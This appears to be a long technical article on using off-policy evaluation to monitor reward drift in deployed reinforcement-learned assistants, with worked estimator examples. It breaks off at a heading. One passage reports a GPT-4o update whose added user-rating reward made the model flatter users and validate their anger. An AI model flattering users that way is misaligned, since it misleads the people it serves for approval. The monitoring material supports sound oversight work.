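# Off-policy evaluation as a monitor of reward drift in deployed reinforcement-learned models

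## What the monitor compares and why it needs another policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well one decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that a different rule made. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to earn more of it. People usually use it before a release, to estimate whether a new rule would do better than the one now running. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) describes this as the typical case, in which data scientists screen new modelling ideas on existing data and then try the promising ones on live users.

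The same calculation can be used to monitor a model after release. Suppose a developer has trained a model by reinforcement learning, deployed it and since updated it. Its reward may have moved away from what an earlier, accepted version would earn, a change we can call reward drift. To detect it, the developer compares the current model's reward with the earlier version's. Only the earlier version's reward requires off-policy evaluation, because that version no longer runs.

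### An assistant with three reward signals

For an assistant that helps office workers with documents and spreadsheets, the situation is the user's message and the conversation so far, and the action is the response. The policy, here a trained language model, gives each possible response a probability in each situation, so the same request can get different responses.

The developer scores every response on three signals, each running from 0 to 1: whether the task succeeded, how the user rated the answer, and how brief it was. A weighted sum turns them into one number (the weights, like all figures for this assistant, are illustrations):

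reward = 0.6 × task success + 0.3 × user rating + 0.1 × brevity

A response that repairs a broken formula (1), gets a middling rating (0.5) and is fairly short (0.8) receives a reward of 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.83. A policy's value is its average reward over all the interactions it would have in a given environment.

Some tasks take several turns, and a complete run from the first request to the last reply is called an episode. For these tasks, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) defines value as the expected discounted sum of rewards, V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less. When a task has only one turn, the sum is a single reward, and the problem is called a contextual bandit.

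The logging policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one whose value is being estimated. Voloshin and colleagues call these the behavior policy and the evaluation policy. An estimate is off-policy when the two policies differ.

From here on, "reward weights" means the coefficients in the sum above (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), which determine how much signals such as user ratings count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) refers to weights in this sense when it says that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes a model's behaviour. The term can also mean the internal parameters of a learned reward model. Many developers have a second model judge the answers instead of writing the scoring rule by hand. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, a judge model produces the reward for a small language model in training. Changing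 the judge's parameters alters what counts as a good answer, even if every coefficient stays the same.

Reward weights can directly affect a policy's behaviour. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes a dispatch system whose reward trades speed against efficiency. Before deployment, the researchers varied the weights and found that the learned policy's predicted actions shifted with them. Because this test used predictions, it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in live operation.

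### Why measured reward changes

Let the baseline policy be the version that the developer accepted in March, and the current policy the version running in June. The monthly logs give these averages:

| | Task success | User rating | Brevity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy, March | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Current policy, June | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Reward rose by 0.03 while task success fell. In the notation of Karampatziakis and colleagues, the average reward, or value, depends on where the situations come from, the policy that picks an action in each, and the reward that follows from a given action in a given situation. A change in any of these could have caused the rise.

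The developer may have updated the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company reverted the update within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

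The users or their tasks may have changed while the policy stayed the same. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the MSN homepage, where a learned policy chose the top news story. A policy trained on one day's data and then left unchanged drew 73% of the clicks that a freshly trained policy drew on the next day, and 46% on the day after that, because the articles and the readers' interests had changed. Chat assistants probably go out of date more slowly, but their use changes too. In the same account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. Users' tastes can also change. If they start to give long answers lower ratings, identical responses earn less reward.

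The third possibility is that the developer changed the scoring. Suppose the weights had gone from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under the new weights, the March averages would give 0.67 and the June averages 0.65, so the rise would become a fall with the same responses. A new judge model or a new length limit in the brevity score has the same effect, so the developer can compare the two periods only after somebody has scored both by the same rule.

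*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) reserves "model drift" for changes in the environment's transitions or reward structure, and looks for them in the behaviour of a fixed policy. The dispatch researchers watch two kinds of chart in production. They read a large shift in the distribution of actions as a possible sign that the policy's behaviour has drifted, and a shift in the features of the situations as a sign that the marketplace has. These charts take little effort and are worth having, but they only roughly separate the two causes. An unchanged policy will also choose different actions when users bring it different requests, and neither chart measures reward.

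### Why the current policy's own average is not enough

Estimating the current policy's own value does not require off-policy evaluation. The policy is already running, so anyone can average the rewards in its log, and an off-policy estimate would only add noise.

A monitor can detect deterioration without off-policy estimates. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) describes a method that monitors only a trained agent's rewards, with no model of the environment or knowledge of the policy. The method uses reference episodes, recorded while the agent works well, to learn how rewards at different moments of an episode vary together. It then tests whether new rewards fall below that pattern. Greenberg and Mannor altered the gravity, mass or control penalty in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the method detected deterioration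 faster and more often than standard tests on the average reward.

The inference is simple because the agent is fixed. If the policy cannot have changed, a fall in reward must come from outside it. But when a developer updates the assistant every few weeks, both the policy and the users differ between March and June, so the two months' average rewards can't show which caused a fall. To separate the two, the developer needs to know what reward the March policy would earn from June's users. No log contains this as a plain average, because the March policy did not answer those users.

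The monitor can use the June records, in which the current policy chose the responses, to estimate what the baseline policy would have earned on the same requests. This is a backward estimate because the target policy is older than the policy that produced the log. If the estimate is 0.70, June's requests were evidently easier, and the current policy is doing slightly worse on them than the baseline would have, even though the raw average rose from 0.65 to 0.68. If the estimate is 0.60, the update looks better than the raw averages suggest. The formula that divides the change in average reward exactly between policy and environment uses this estimate.

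The forward estimate works in the opposite direction, using the baseline policy's logs to estimate the value of a candidate that the developer has not yet released. It is weak as a monitor because its data predate the release. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that ordinary estimators give the value a policy would have had during the period of the logs, which is a valid forecast only if users and rewards stay the same. After the release, the estimate can still serve as a prediction to compare with the reward the new policy earns, although a mismatch could come from changed users, estimation error or both. A backward estimate is less affected by this problem because its logs come from the period being monitored.

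A developer can also measure the baseline's present value without estimating across policies, by keeping the old version running for a small random share of users. This is an A/B test left running, and it gives a clearer answer where it is practical. But it requires serving an outdated model to those users and maintaining it for as long as the comparison lasts. The case for off-policy evaluation is strongest when there are many policies to compare, because one log can be used to evaluate them all, while an A/B test must divide the traffic among them. Agarwal and colleagues give error bounds for both methods, and with a single baseline the bounds favour the A/B test. These are worst-case bounds, though, and two successive versions of one assistant may be similar enough for the off-policy estimate to be far more precise than its bound.

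### What each record must contain

Logs that suffice for computing averages usually lack some of the data needed to estimate another policy's value, and most of the missing data cannot be reconstructed later. The log needs the following entries for each interaction.

| Entry | In the running example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The message, the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions, as they stood at that moment | Working out how likely another policy would have been to give the same response |
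| Action | The response that the policy chose, before any filter or editor changed it | Linking the reward to a choice |
| Probability | The probability that the policy gave to this response when choosing it | Correcting for responses that the logging policy favoured more or less than the target policy would |
| Reward components | Success 1, rating 0.5, brevity 0.8, and not only the total of 0.83 | Scoring old and new records by one rule |
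| Time | When the request came and when each reward arrived | Separating March's users from June's |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Knowing which policy wrote the record |

The core of the table comes from the Decision Service, the Microsoft system behind the MSN experiment, which logs the situation, action, reward and probability for every decision. Agarwal and colleagues insist on recording the probability at the moment of choice because they had seen the errors that arise otherwise. At MSN, editors sometimes override the policy and pin a story to the top of the page. A typical system then logs the editor's story with the probability of the story the policy chose. When the team simulated this error by overriding 10% of the actions in a day of training data, the performance estimates from training and testing differed by a factor of three. With correct records, they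 agreed to within 5%.

Smaller faults also caused discrepancies. Replacing the browsing history in 20% of the records with default values, to simulate another process changing it between the decision and the training, produced a discrepancy of a factor of 1.2. Rewards that arrived sooner for some articles than for others produced a factor of 1.3. Uneven delays can be fixed by waiting the same period for every reward, ten minutes at MSN, and recording a default such as zero if none arrives. A user's rating of a chat answer can take much longer, so the assistant's developer would have to choose a longer wait and accept a slower monitor.

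Storing the reward components separately ensures that a change of weights does not invalidate the comparison. The Decision Service lets users test a new reward metric on old logs if the logs contain the data the metric needs. It also records which policy made each decision and controls the random numbers, so engineers can replay a decision exactly.

### Documented practice and proposal

Forward estimates are already used in practice. Horizon, Facebook's platform for applied reinforcement learning, automatically runs a set of estimators on logged data, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Facebook uses the results to decide which policies to test online. Facebook (2018) published a sample chart in which the new policy's estimate is about 2, where 1.0 means parity with the logging policy. Microsoft used two weeks of data from June 2018 to estimate user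 engagement with personalised slots on the Xbox home screen, then ran the system in production for two weeks that November. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, maxpagels teaches the practice to users of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning library. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) applies it to old A/B tests to choose among adaptive policies before deployment, and leaves changing environments to future work.

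Backward estimates are less well documented, but one commercial product reported them. Azure Personalizer, a Microsoft service that chose content for websites and apps until Microsoft retired it on October 1, 2026, estimated the baseline's average reward and gave a confidence band. Microsoft's documentation described the estimate as "computed probabilistically". The service's optimisation reports showed it beside the running policy's reward. If reward dipped, the documentation suggested temporarily switching to Apprentice mode, in which the application's existing logic made the decisions and the learner only observed. A person had to make that switch. *Application Testing*, a 2018 patent application by Slivkins, Langford and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a similar dashboard that shows the running policy's measured reward next to computed rewards for a baseline and for hypothetical policies,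 but it isn't evidence that the dashboard was used.

In the Decision Service paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest automatically rolling a policy back if it "deviates too much from how the previous best policy would have performed", using a backward estimate to trigger the rollback. They report that several deployments planned to add alerts based on such estimates, but that none had yet done so in production.

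The evidence is weaker still for language models. Papers such as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) study off-policy evaluation of language-model agents, but they do not describe a deployed monitor. OpenAI's description of how it reviewed and monitored GPT-4o lists evaluation datasets, expert testing, small A/B tests and direct monitoring of user feedback, but does not mention estimating the reward the previous model would have earned from the same users. No AI laboratory appears to have published an account of a complete system for a frontier language model, one that logs probabilities, uses them to estimate the previous model's reward, raises an alarm and restores earlier reward weights. The parts exist separately, and most of the experience with them comes from systems that choose among a few dozen articles or a handful of advertisements,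 where the probability of an action is easy to record and the same action comes up thousands of times a day.

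## How a policy's reward is estimated from another policy's records

People often ask the office assistant to repair a broken spreadsheet formula. Suppose it can give only a short answer with the corrected formula or a full answer that also explains the mistake. The current policy, which produced the June log, gives the short answer with probability 0.8 and the full answer with probability 0.2. The baseline policy from March gives them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. The developer wants to know what reward the baseline would receive on June's requests, so the current policy is the logging policy and the baseline is the target policy.

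Suppose the true average reward is 0.6 for short answers and 0.8 for full answers. The current policy's value is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the baseline's is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the update lowered the average reward per request by 0.08. The developer doesn't know the true averages for short and full answers, and has to estimate the baseline's value of 0.72 from the log.

### Reweighting the logged rewards

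Write μ(a|x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, π(a|x) for the same probability under the target policy, and r(a, x) for the average reward that follows. In a given situation, the target policy's value is

V(π) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r(a, x)

The log contains actions in the proportions of μ instead of π. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

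V(π) = Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r(a, x)

This is now an average over actions drawn from the logging policy, which is what the log supplies. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. To estimate the target policy's value over all situations, the developer multiplies each logged reward by its weight and takes the average of the n records:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and researchers on recommender systems often call it inverse propensity scoring. In the example, a short answer has a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and a full answer has 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The baseline would give full answers three times as often as the current policy does, so each one in the log counts three times.

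The estimate is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many logs of the same size would average out to the true value. This depends on coverage, because if the current policy never gave full answers, the log would contain no rewards for them and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

The estimate also depends on r(a, x) being the same whichever policy chose the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* divides this condition into two requirements. The observed outcome must be the outcome of the action taken, and the recorded history must account for whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. A model that acts only on its logged input meets the second requirement by design. Voloshin and colleagues warn that the second requirement often fails when people made the logged decisions, because they may have used information that nobody recorded. A retrieved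 document missing from the assistant's log would cause the same problem.

### Ten records worked by hand

Suppose the June log holds ten of these requests.

| Logged answer | Records | Rewards | Total reward | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Full | 3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 7.2 |

The plain estimate is (2.1 + 7.2) / 10 = 0.93, far above the true 0.72. The whole error comes from which actions happened to be drawn, because the average rewards in the log, 0.6 for short answers and 0.8 for full ones, exactly match the true averages. The current policy gives two full answers in ten requests on average, but here it gave three, and the extra one had a weight of 3. With only one full answer and the same average rewards, the estimate would have been 0.51. These overestimates and underestimates cancel over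 many logs, but the developer has only one log. The estimate can even exceed 1, the maximum possible reward. If all three full answers had earned 1, it would have been 1.11.

The weights themselves show that something is off. On average they should equal 1, so ten of them should add up to about 10, but these add up to 7 × 0.5 + 3 × 3 = 12.5. The self-normalised estimator divides by this sum instead of by the number of records:

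V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This gives 9.3 / 12.5 = 0.744. The result is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it can't fall outside their range, but the estimator has a small bias. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged reward, which averages 0.64, the current policy's value. A monitor with very little data would therefore tend to show no change. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which makes the estimator consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the log grows.

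### Adding a model of the reward

A developer can avoid weights altogether by fitting a model r̂(a, x) that predicts the reward from the situation and the action. (This model only serves the estimate. It need not be the judge model that scores answers in training.) The direct method averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · r̂(a, xᵢ)

Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.6 for short answers but predicts 0.7 for full answers, which are rare in its training data. The direct estimate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66. The ten logged rewards also average 0.66, so the developer would conclude that the update had not changed the average reward. A larger log helps only if the model can learn the right value from it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the model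 is too simple to represent the true values, the size of the resulting bias is generally hard to determine from the data.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records only to correct them:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · r̂(a, xᵢ) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(aᵢ, xᵢ)) ]

In the example, the prediction errors for the short answers add up to zero. For the full answers, they are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3. Multiplying 0.3 by the weight of 3 and dividing by ten gives a correction of 0.09, so the estimate is 0.66 + 0.09 = 0.75.

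| Estimator | These ten records | Average over many such logs | Spread due to the draw of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Self-normalised | 0.744 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Direct | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| True value | 0.72 | 0.72 | |

The last column gives each estimator's standard deviation across logs of ten records, assuming every answer earns exactly its average reward and the model stays fixed. The plain estimator is right on average but too noisy to detect a difference of 0.08. The direct estimator is steady but wrong on average. The doubly robust estimator is right on average and much less noisy than the plain one, because it multiplies the large weight by a prediction error of 0.1 instead of a reward of 0.8.

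Rewards vary even when the situation and action are the same, and the reward model can't remove that noise. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) describes a severe case in online advertising, where roughly one display in a thousand earns a click. Even the best model predicts about 0.001, while the reward is 0 or 1. Subtracting the prediction therefore changes almost nothing, and the doubly robust estimate is about as noisy as the plain one. The doubly robust method should work better with the assistant's graded scores. If the reward were only an occasional thumbs-up, it would resemble the advertising case.

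Jiang and Li add that the doubly robust estimate is unbiased only if neither the target policy nor the reward model depends on the records used to compute it. A developer screening a new policy may have trained it on those records. A backward estimate avoids this problem because the baseline policy is older than the log. The developer still has to fit the reward model on separate data, for example by randomly splitting the June log in two.

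### What happens when the probabilities or the model are wrong

The name "doubly robust" comes from statistics, where Rotnitzky and Robins studied the technique in 1995. Others later brought it to contextual bandits, and Jiang and Li extended it to tasks with several steps. It refers to the two chances the estimator has of being right. Suppose the log gives the logging probability as μ̂(a|x) when it was really μ(a|x). Taking the average of the doubly robust formula over many records and subtracting the true value leaves this error in each situation:

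error = Σₐ π(a|x) · [1 − μ(a|x) / μ̂(a|x)] · [r̂(a, x) − r(a, x)]

The first square bracket is zero if the probabilities are right, and the second is zero if the reward model is right. Each term is the product of the two brackets, so the error is zero if either the probabilities or the reward model is right.

If a fault made the example's log record a probability of 0.5 for both answers, the weights would be 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 0.5 and 3. With a correct reward model, the estimate would still approach 0.72, because the prediction errors would average zero whatever their weights. With the model that predicts 0.7 for full answers, the estimate's error would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 / 0.5) × (−0.1) = −0.036, so the estimate would approach 0.684, which is still closer to 0.72 than the model's own 0.66.

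The doubly robust estimate can also be worse than the direct one when both the reward model and the logged probabilities are wrong. If the log recorded a probability of 0.05 for a full answer when the true probability was 0.2, the answer's weight would be 12. The doubly robust estimate would then approach 0.90, which is three times as far from the truth as the direct estimate and on the other side of it. The doubly robust estimate does worse whenever μ is more than twice μ̂ for the actions that the model gets wrong. Voloshin and colleagues found in their experiments that importance sampling and doubly robust methods did worse than simple direct ones when the logging policy had to be estimated and the estimate was poor.

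If the assistant's serving software records the correct probability with every response, the first bracket is always zero and the reward model only reduces noise. If the log is faulty, as with the overridden news stories at MSN, the estimate can still be accurate, but only if the reward model is close to correct.

### Tasks with several turns

In a longer task, the target policy might differ from the logging policy at every turn, and each choice influences what the user writes next. Let wₜ be the importance weight of the response at turn t, counting from 0, and let ρₜ = w₀ × w₁ × … × wₜ be the product of the weights so far. The oldest form of the estimator multiplies the whole episode's discounted reward by the final product and averages over episodes:

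V̂ = average of ρ_T · (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀr_T), where T is the last turn

This includes more weights than it needs, because a response at the third turn can't affect the reward at the first. The per-decision estimator gives each reward only the weights of the turns up to that point:

V̂ = average of (ρ₀r₀ + γρ₁r₁ + … + γᵀρ_T r_T)

Suppose an episode has three turns with weights of 0.5, 3 and 0.5. The running products ρₜ are then 0.5, 1.5 and 0.75. The older form multiplies all three rewards by 0.75, while the per-decision form multiplies the first by 0.5, the second by 1.5 and the third by 0.75. Both are unbiased, and the per-decision form is usually less noisy. Dividing each ρₜ by its average across all episodes gives the self-normalised version, which is biased but consistent. Jiang and Li describe it as the most practical estimator of this kind, although its noise can also grow quickly with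 the number of turns.

Fitted Q evaluation extends the direct method to several turns without using weights. It learns a function Q(x, a), the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in situation x and then following the target policy. It starts with Q₀ = 0 everywhere. In round k, it calculates for every logged turn

yₜ = rₜ + γ Σₐ π(a|xₜ₊₁) · Qₖ₋₁(xₜ₊₁, a)

and fits Qₖ to minimise the average of (Qₖ(xₜ, aₜ) − yₜ)². After the final turn there is no future reward, so yₜ is just rₜ. The first round learns the immediate reward, the second learns the reward over two turns, and the process continues until it covers the whole episode. The estimated value is the average over starting situations of Σₐ π(a|x₀) · Q(x₀, a). For a task with one turn, this is the direct method again.

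The method has the same kind of bias as the direct method. If the function being fitted can't represent the true Q, the result is wrong by an unknown amount, and errors in one round carry into the next. One can instead learn a model of how situations follow one another and simulate the target policy in it. Voloshin and colleagues found that this tended to work poorly in complex environments, where small errors in the learned model compounded over long episodes.

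Jiang and Li combine the two approaches by working backwards from the end of each episode. Let D₍T+1₎ = 0 after the last turn, and at each earlier turn calculate

Dₜ = V̂(xₜ) + wₜ · [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ)]

where Q̂ is a learned Q function and V̂(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · Q̂(x, a). The average of D₀ over episodes is the doubly robust estimate. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula turns into the per-decision estimator, so that estimator is the special case in which the model contributes nothing.

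Their variance formula shows that a good Q̂ reduces the noise from the logging policy's random choice of actions, but not the noise from the rewards or from what happens after each action. In a conversation, a user might reply to the same answer with thanks, a correction or a new request, and this randomness remains even when Q̂ is perfect.

### Comparisons in simulation

These formulas show what each estimator does on average. To find out how accurate the estimators are in practice, researchers need to know the target policy's true value, which they can readily measure in simulation. In their 2019 benchmark, Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 methods in eight environments, ranging from small graphs to Enduro, an Atari racing game with only pixels as input. For each experiment, they ran the target policy 10,000 times to measure its value, then applied the methods to data from another policy.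 They repeated every experiment ten times and varied the length of the task, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the distance between the two policies.

They found "no clear-cut winner" when they counted how often each method came within 10% of the best one in the same experiment. Of the methods they recommend, MAGIC did so most often, at 30%. It is a hybrid that uses a doubly robust estimate for part of an episode and fitted Q evaluation for the rest. Fitted Q evaluation alone reached 23.7%, and per-decision self-normalised importance sampling reached 4.7%. They still recommend this form of importance sampling for short tasks in which the two policies are similar.

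The results contradicted several common beliefs. Doubly robust methods did worse than direct ones in some random environments and long tasks, though they were clearly better when the learned model lacked important information about the situation. Task length was also not always the main source of error. Starting from a short task with similar policies, lengthening the task made the estimates about ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the divergence between the policies made them about a hundred times less accurate.

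In Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat the average of the logged rewards. That average is just the logging policy's value, so in a similar environment these methods would give a monitor no information about the baseline.

Even with the benchmark, it is hard for a developer to choose a method, because the best one depends on conditions that are difficult to check from a log. Voloshin and colleagues said that the field lacked a systematic way to choose. Cief, Kveton and Kompan, in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose cross-validation, the usual way to choose between models in ordinary machine learning, and report that it works in a variety of cases. Many people had thought cross-validation was impossible for off-policy evaluation, because the log contains no direct measurement of the target policy's value to check estimates against.

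### Comparisons with live tests

Companies can check the estimates against A/B tests. In 2018, Gilotte and colleagues did this with 39 past tests at Criteo, an advertising company. The tests covered a few hundred billion personalised product recommendations. For each test, they used the production policy's log to estimate how much the new policy would change a click-based measure, and compared that with the change the test had found.

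Plain and self-normalised estimates were too noisy to show whether any new policy was better or worse. The researchers therefore capped every weight at 100, which reduces noise but adds bias, and compared four ways of dealing with the bias.

| Treatment of the capped weights | Correlation with the measured change | Share of real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.64 |
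| Self-normalised over the whole log | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Self-normalised within groups with similar predicted reward | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Rescaled for each situation | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.16 |

The best correlation, 0.49, is only moderate, but the order of the four methods is informative, and a small example from the paper explains it. Of a shop's visitors, 10% are registered customers and 90% are unknown. Under the production policy, the shop earns 10 units from each registered customer and 1 from each unknown visitor. A new policy raises the 10 to 12 and leaves the 1 unchanged, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Because the new policy acts differently only towards registered customers, capping removes 30% of their weight and leaves the unknown visitors' weight unchanged. Self-normalising over the whole log spreads the missing weight across everyone and produces an estimate of 1.8,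 which makes the better policy look worse than the old one. Correcting each group separately avoids this error.

An update to the assistant could easily affect one kind of user more than others, so a monitor should make this correction too. When rewards can't be negative, capping without correction always lowers the target policy's expected estimate. In Criteo's screening, this bias hid improvements in new policies. In a backward estimate, the target is the old policy, which serves as the baseline, so the bias would make the old policy look worse than it was and could hide a decline in the current one.

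The more recent study, *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025), has better results. Adyen, a payment company, adjusts the details of transactions to make banks more likely to authorise them. An internal analysis had found that 58% of its A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing time a year. Egg compared offline estimates with the results of A/B tests completed over a year. The correlation for plain and self-normalised importance sampling stayed above 0.8 every week. The correlation for the direct method was negative, and for the doubly robust method it was around zero.

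The success of plain importance sampling surprised Egg, because the policies differed a lot, which tends to produce large weights and noisy estimates. Adyen's models normally pick the action with the best score, so the log held no useful probabilities for most traffic, and the team had to use a portion in which the system chose at random. Egg credits the good result largely to scale, because most of the noise disappeared after about a million transactions. The direct method's failure was less surprising, since its reward model may have been bad. The doubly robust estimator used the same model, but with correct probabilities a bad model makes that estimator noisier without biasing it. Its near-zero correlation therefore suggests either very large prediction errors or some fault in the probabilities as well, and Egg doesn't settle which.

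The gap between 0.8 and Criteo's 0.49 may partly reflect different measurements. Gilotte and colleagues correlated the estimated and measured change between two policies, whereas Egg appears to have correlated the estimated and measured level of each policy's result. Levels are easier to predict because some weeks or groups of payments have higher authorisation rates whatever the policy does. A monitor has to detect changes, so Criteo's figure is more relevant, although it is older and comes from a system with far more actions. Egg also omits the number of tests in the comparison and the typical size of the errors.

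*Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (2025) covers a situation closer to reward drift. Two A/B tests had each measured a new payment policy, and the second policy showed the larger improvement. But the tests ran under different conditions, so this did not prove that the second policy was better. The researchers used off-policy evaluation to simulate how the two policies would compare under similar conditions. They also wanted to learn from the data which payment policy would have been best in the past.

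### Screening candidates before a live test

The results from Criteo and Adyen support using the estimates to decide which new policies to test live, which is how Adyen uses them. Egg considers discarding a good policy by mistake worse than letting a bad one through, because a bad policy will fail the A/B test, while nobody will look at a discarded one again. Gilotte and colleagues make the same argument.

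None of this evidence supports skipping the live test. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, reports that offline and online results often correlate weakly or not at all. Some of the offline methods it refers to are simpler than those described here, but Criteo's results show that the better estimators have the same problem. According to *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026), live experiments remain the standard way to evaluate changes to systems that people use.

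Monitoring requires more of an estimate than screening does, because screening only requires ranking the candidate policies correctly. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) use this in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* to evaluate robots that learn to grasp objects. Importance sampling does not suit their policies, which always take the action with the highest predicted value. Instead of estimating the reward, the researchers designed a score that only has to rise and fall with it. They report that the score reliably predicted which policies would do better, including when they moved policies trained in simulation to real robots.

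The assistant's developer can't use a score of this kind to determine whether the baseline would earn 0.72 or 0.64. A high correlation between estimates and measured values isn't enough either. An estimator that is always 0.1 too low would correlate perfectly with the true values, but it would put the baseline at 0.62, below the current policy's 0.64, when the baseline is actually better by 0.08. To trust a monitor, a developer needs to know the size and direction of its errors.

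The comparisons at Criteo and Adyen also concern new policies, whereas a monitor estimates an old one. An A/B test provides the data to check estimates of the old policy too, because it logs both policies over the same weeks. Gilotte and colleagues note that they could have run a second offline comparison on each new policy's log, but they kept only one per test because two comparisons with the same measured result would not have been independent. A developer who runs a small A/B test at every release could use the new policy's log to estimate the old policy's value, then compare that estimate with the old policy's measured reward. After several releases, the differences would show how large the monitor's errors are on that developer's system, at least in the weeks just after an update.

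## Why the estimates fail when the policies diverge

An A/B test at release measures the monitor's errors while the old and new policies are still fairly similar. If the developer keeps updating the assistant and comparing it with the March baseline, the two policies will usually become less similar. In the example so far, the current policy gives full answers with probability 0.2 and the baseline with probability 0.6. Suppose later updates make full answers rarer, while the baseline and its true value of 0.72 stay the same.

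### Where the variance comes from

If every answer earns exactly its average reward, the variance of the plain estimate from n records is

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · [ Σₐ μ(a) · w(a)² · r(a)² − V(π)² ]

Because w = π/μ, each term in the sum equals π² · r² / μ. If the current policy halves its probability of giving a full answer, the log contains half as many full answers, but the squared weight of each is four times as large, so their contribution to the sum doubles.

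| Current policy's probability of a full answer | Weight of a full answer | Expected squared weight | Records needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3.8 | 4,600 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 7.4 | 10,400 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 36.2 | 56,400 |

In the last row, a log of 100 records will usually contain zero, one or two full answers, giving estimates of 0.24, 0.72 and 1.20 respectively.

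### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) summarises how uneven the weights are:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal, and falls close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. The ten June records have seven weights of 0.5 and three of 3, so their ESS is 12.5² / 28.75 ≈ 5.4.

Dividing the ESS by n gives the square of the average weight over the average squared weight. As the log grows, the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches its expected value under the logging policy, E[w²]. The chi-squared divergence of the target policy from the logging policy is

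χ² = E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 2E[w] + 1 = E[w²] − 1

The ESS share therefore tends to 1 / E[w²], or

ESS / n → 1 / (1 + χ²)

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) derives this relation and uses it to show that the sample size n must be well above 1 + χ². If n grows more slowly than 1 + χ² as the two distributions move apart, then, under a condition on how much the weights vary, the error does not shrink to zero for some bounded reward.

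In the running example E[w²] is 2, so the share is 50%. With 10,000 records, the self-normalised estimate would be about as precise as an average of 5,000 rewards earned by the baseline. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate's standard error is about 0.003. With a share of 0.8%, the same log would give about the precision of 80 such rewards, and the standard error would be 0.022.

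The divergence depends on which policy produced the log. When the current policy gives full answers with probability 0.01, the backward estimate has an ESS share of 2.8%. The forward estimate, made from the baseline's log, has a share of 41% because the baseline often gives both kinds of answer. If training narrows a policy to fewer kinds of answer, the monitor's backward estimates will therefore be less reliable than the forward estimates used to screen the policy before release.

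### Longer tasks
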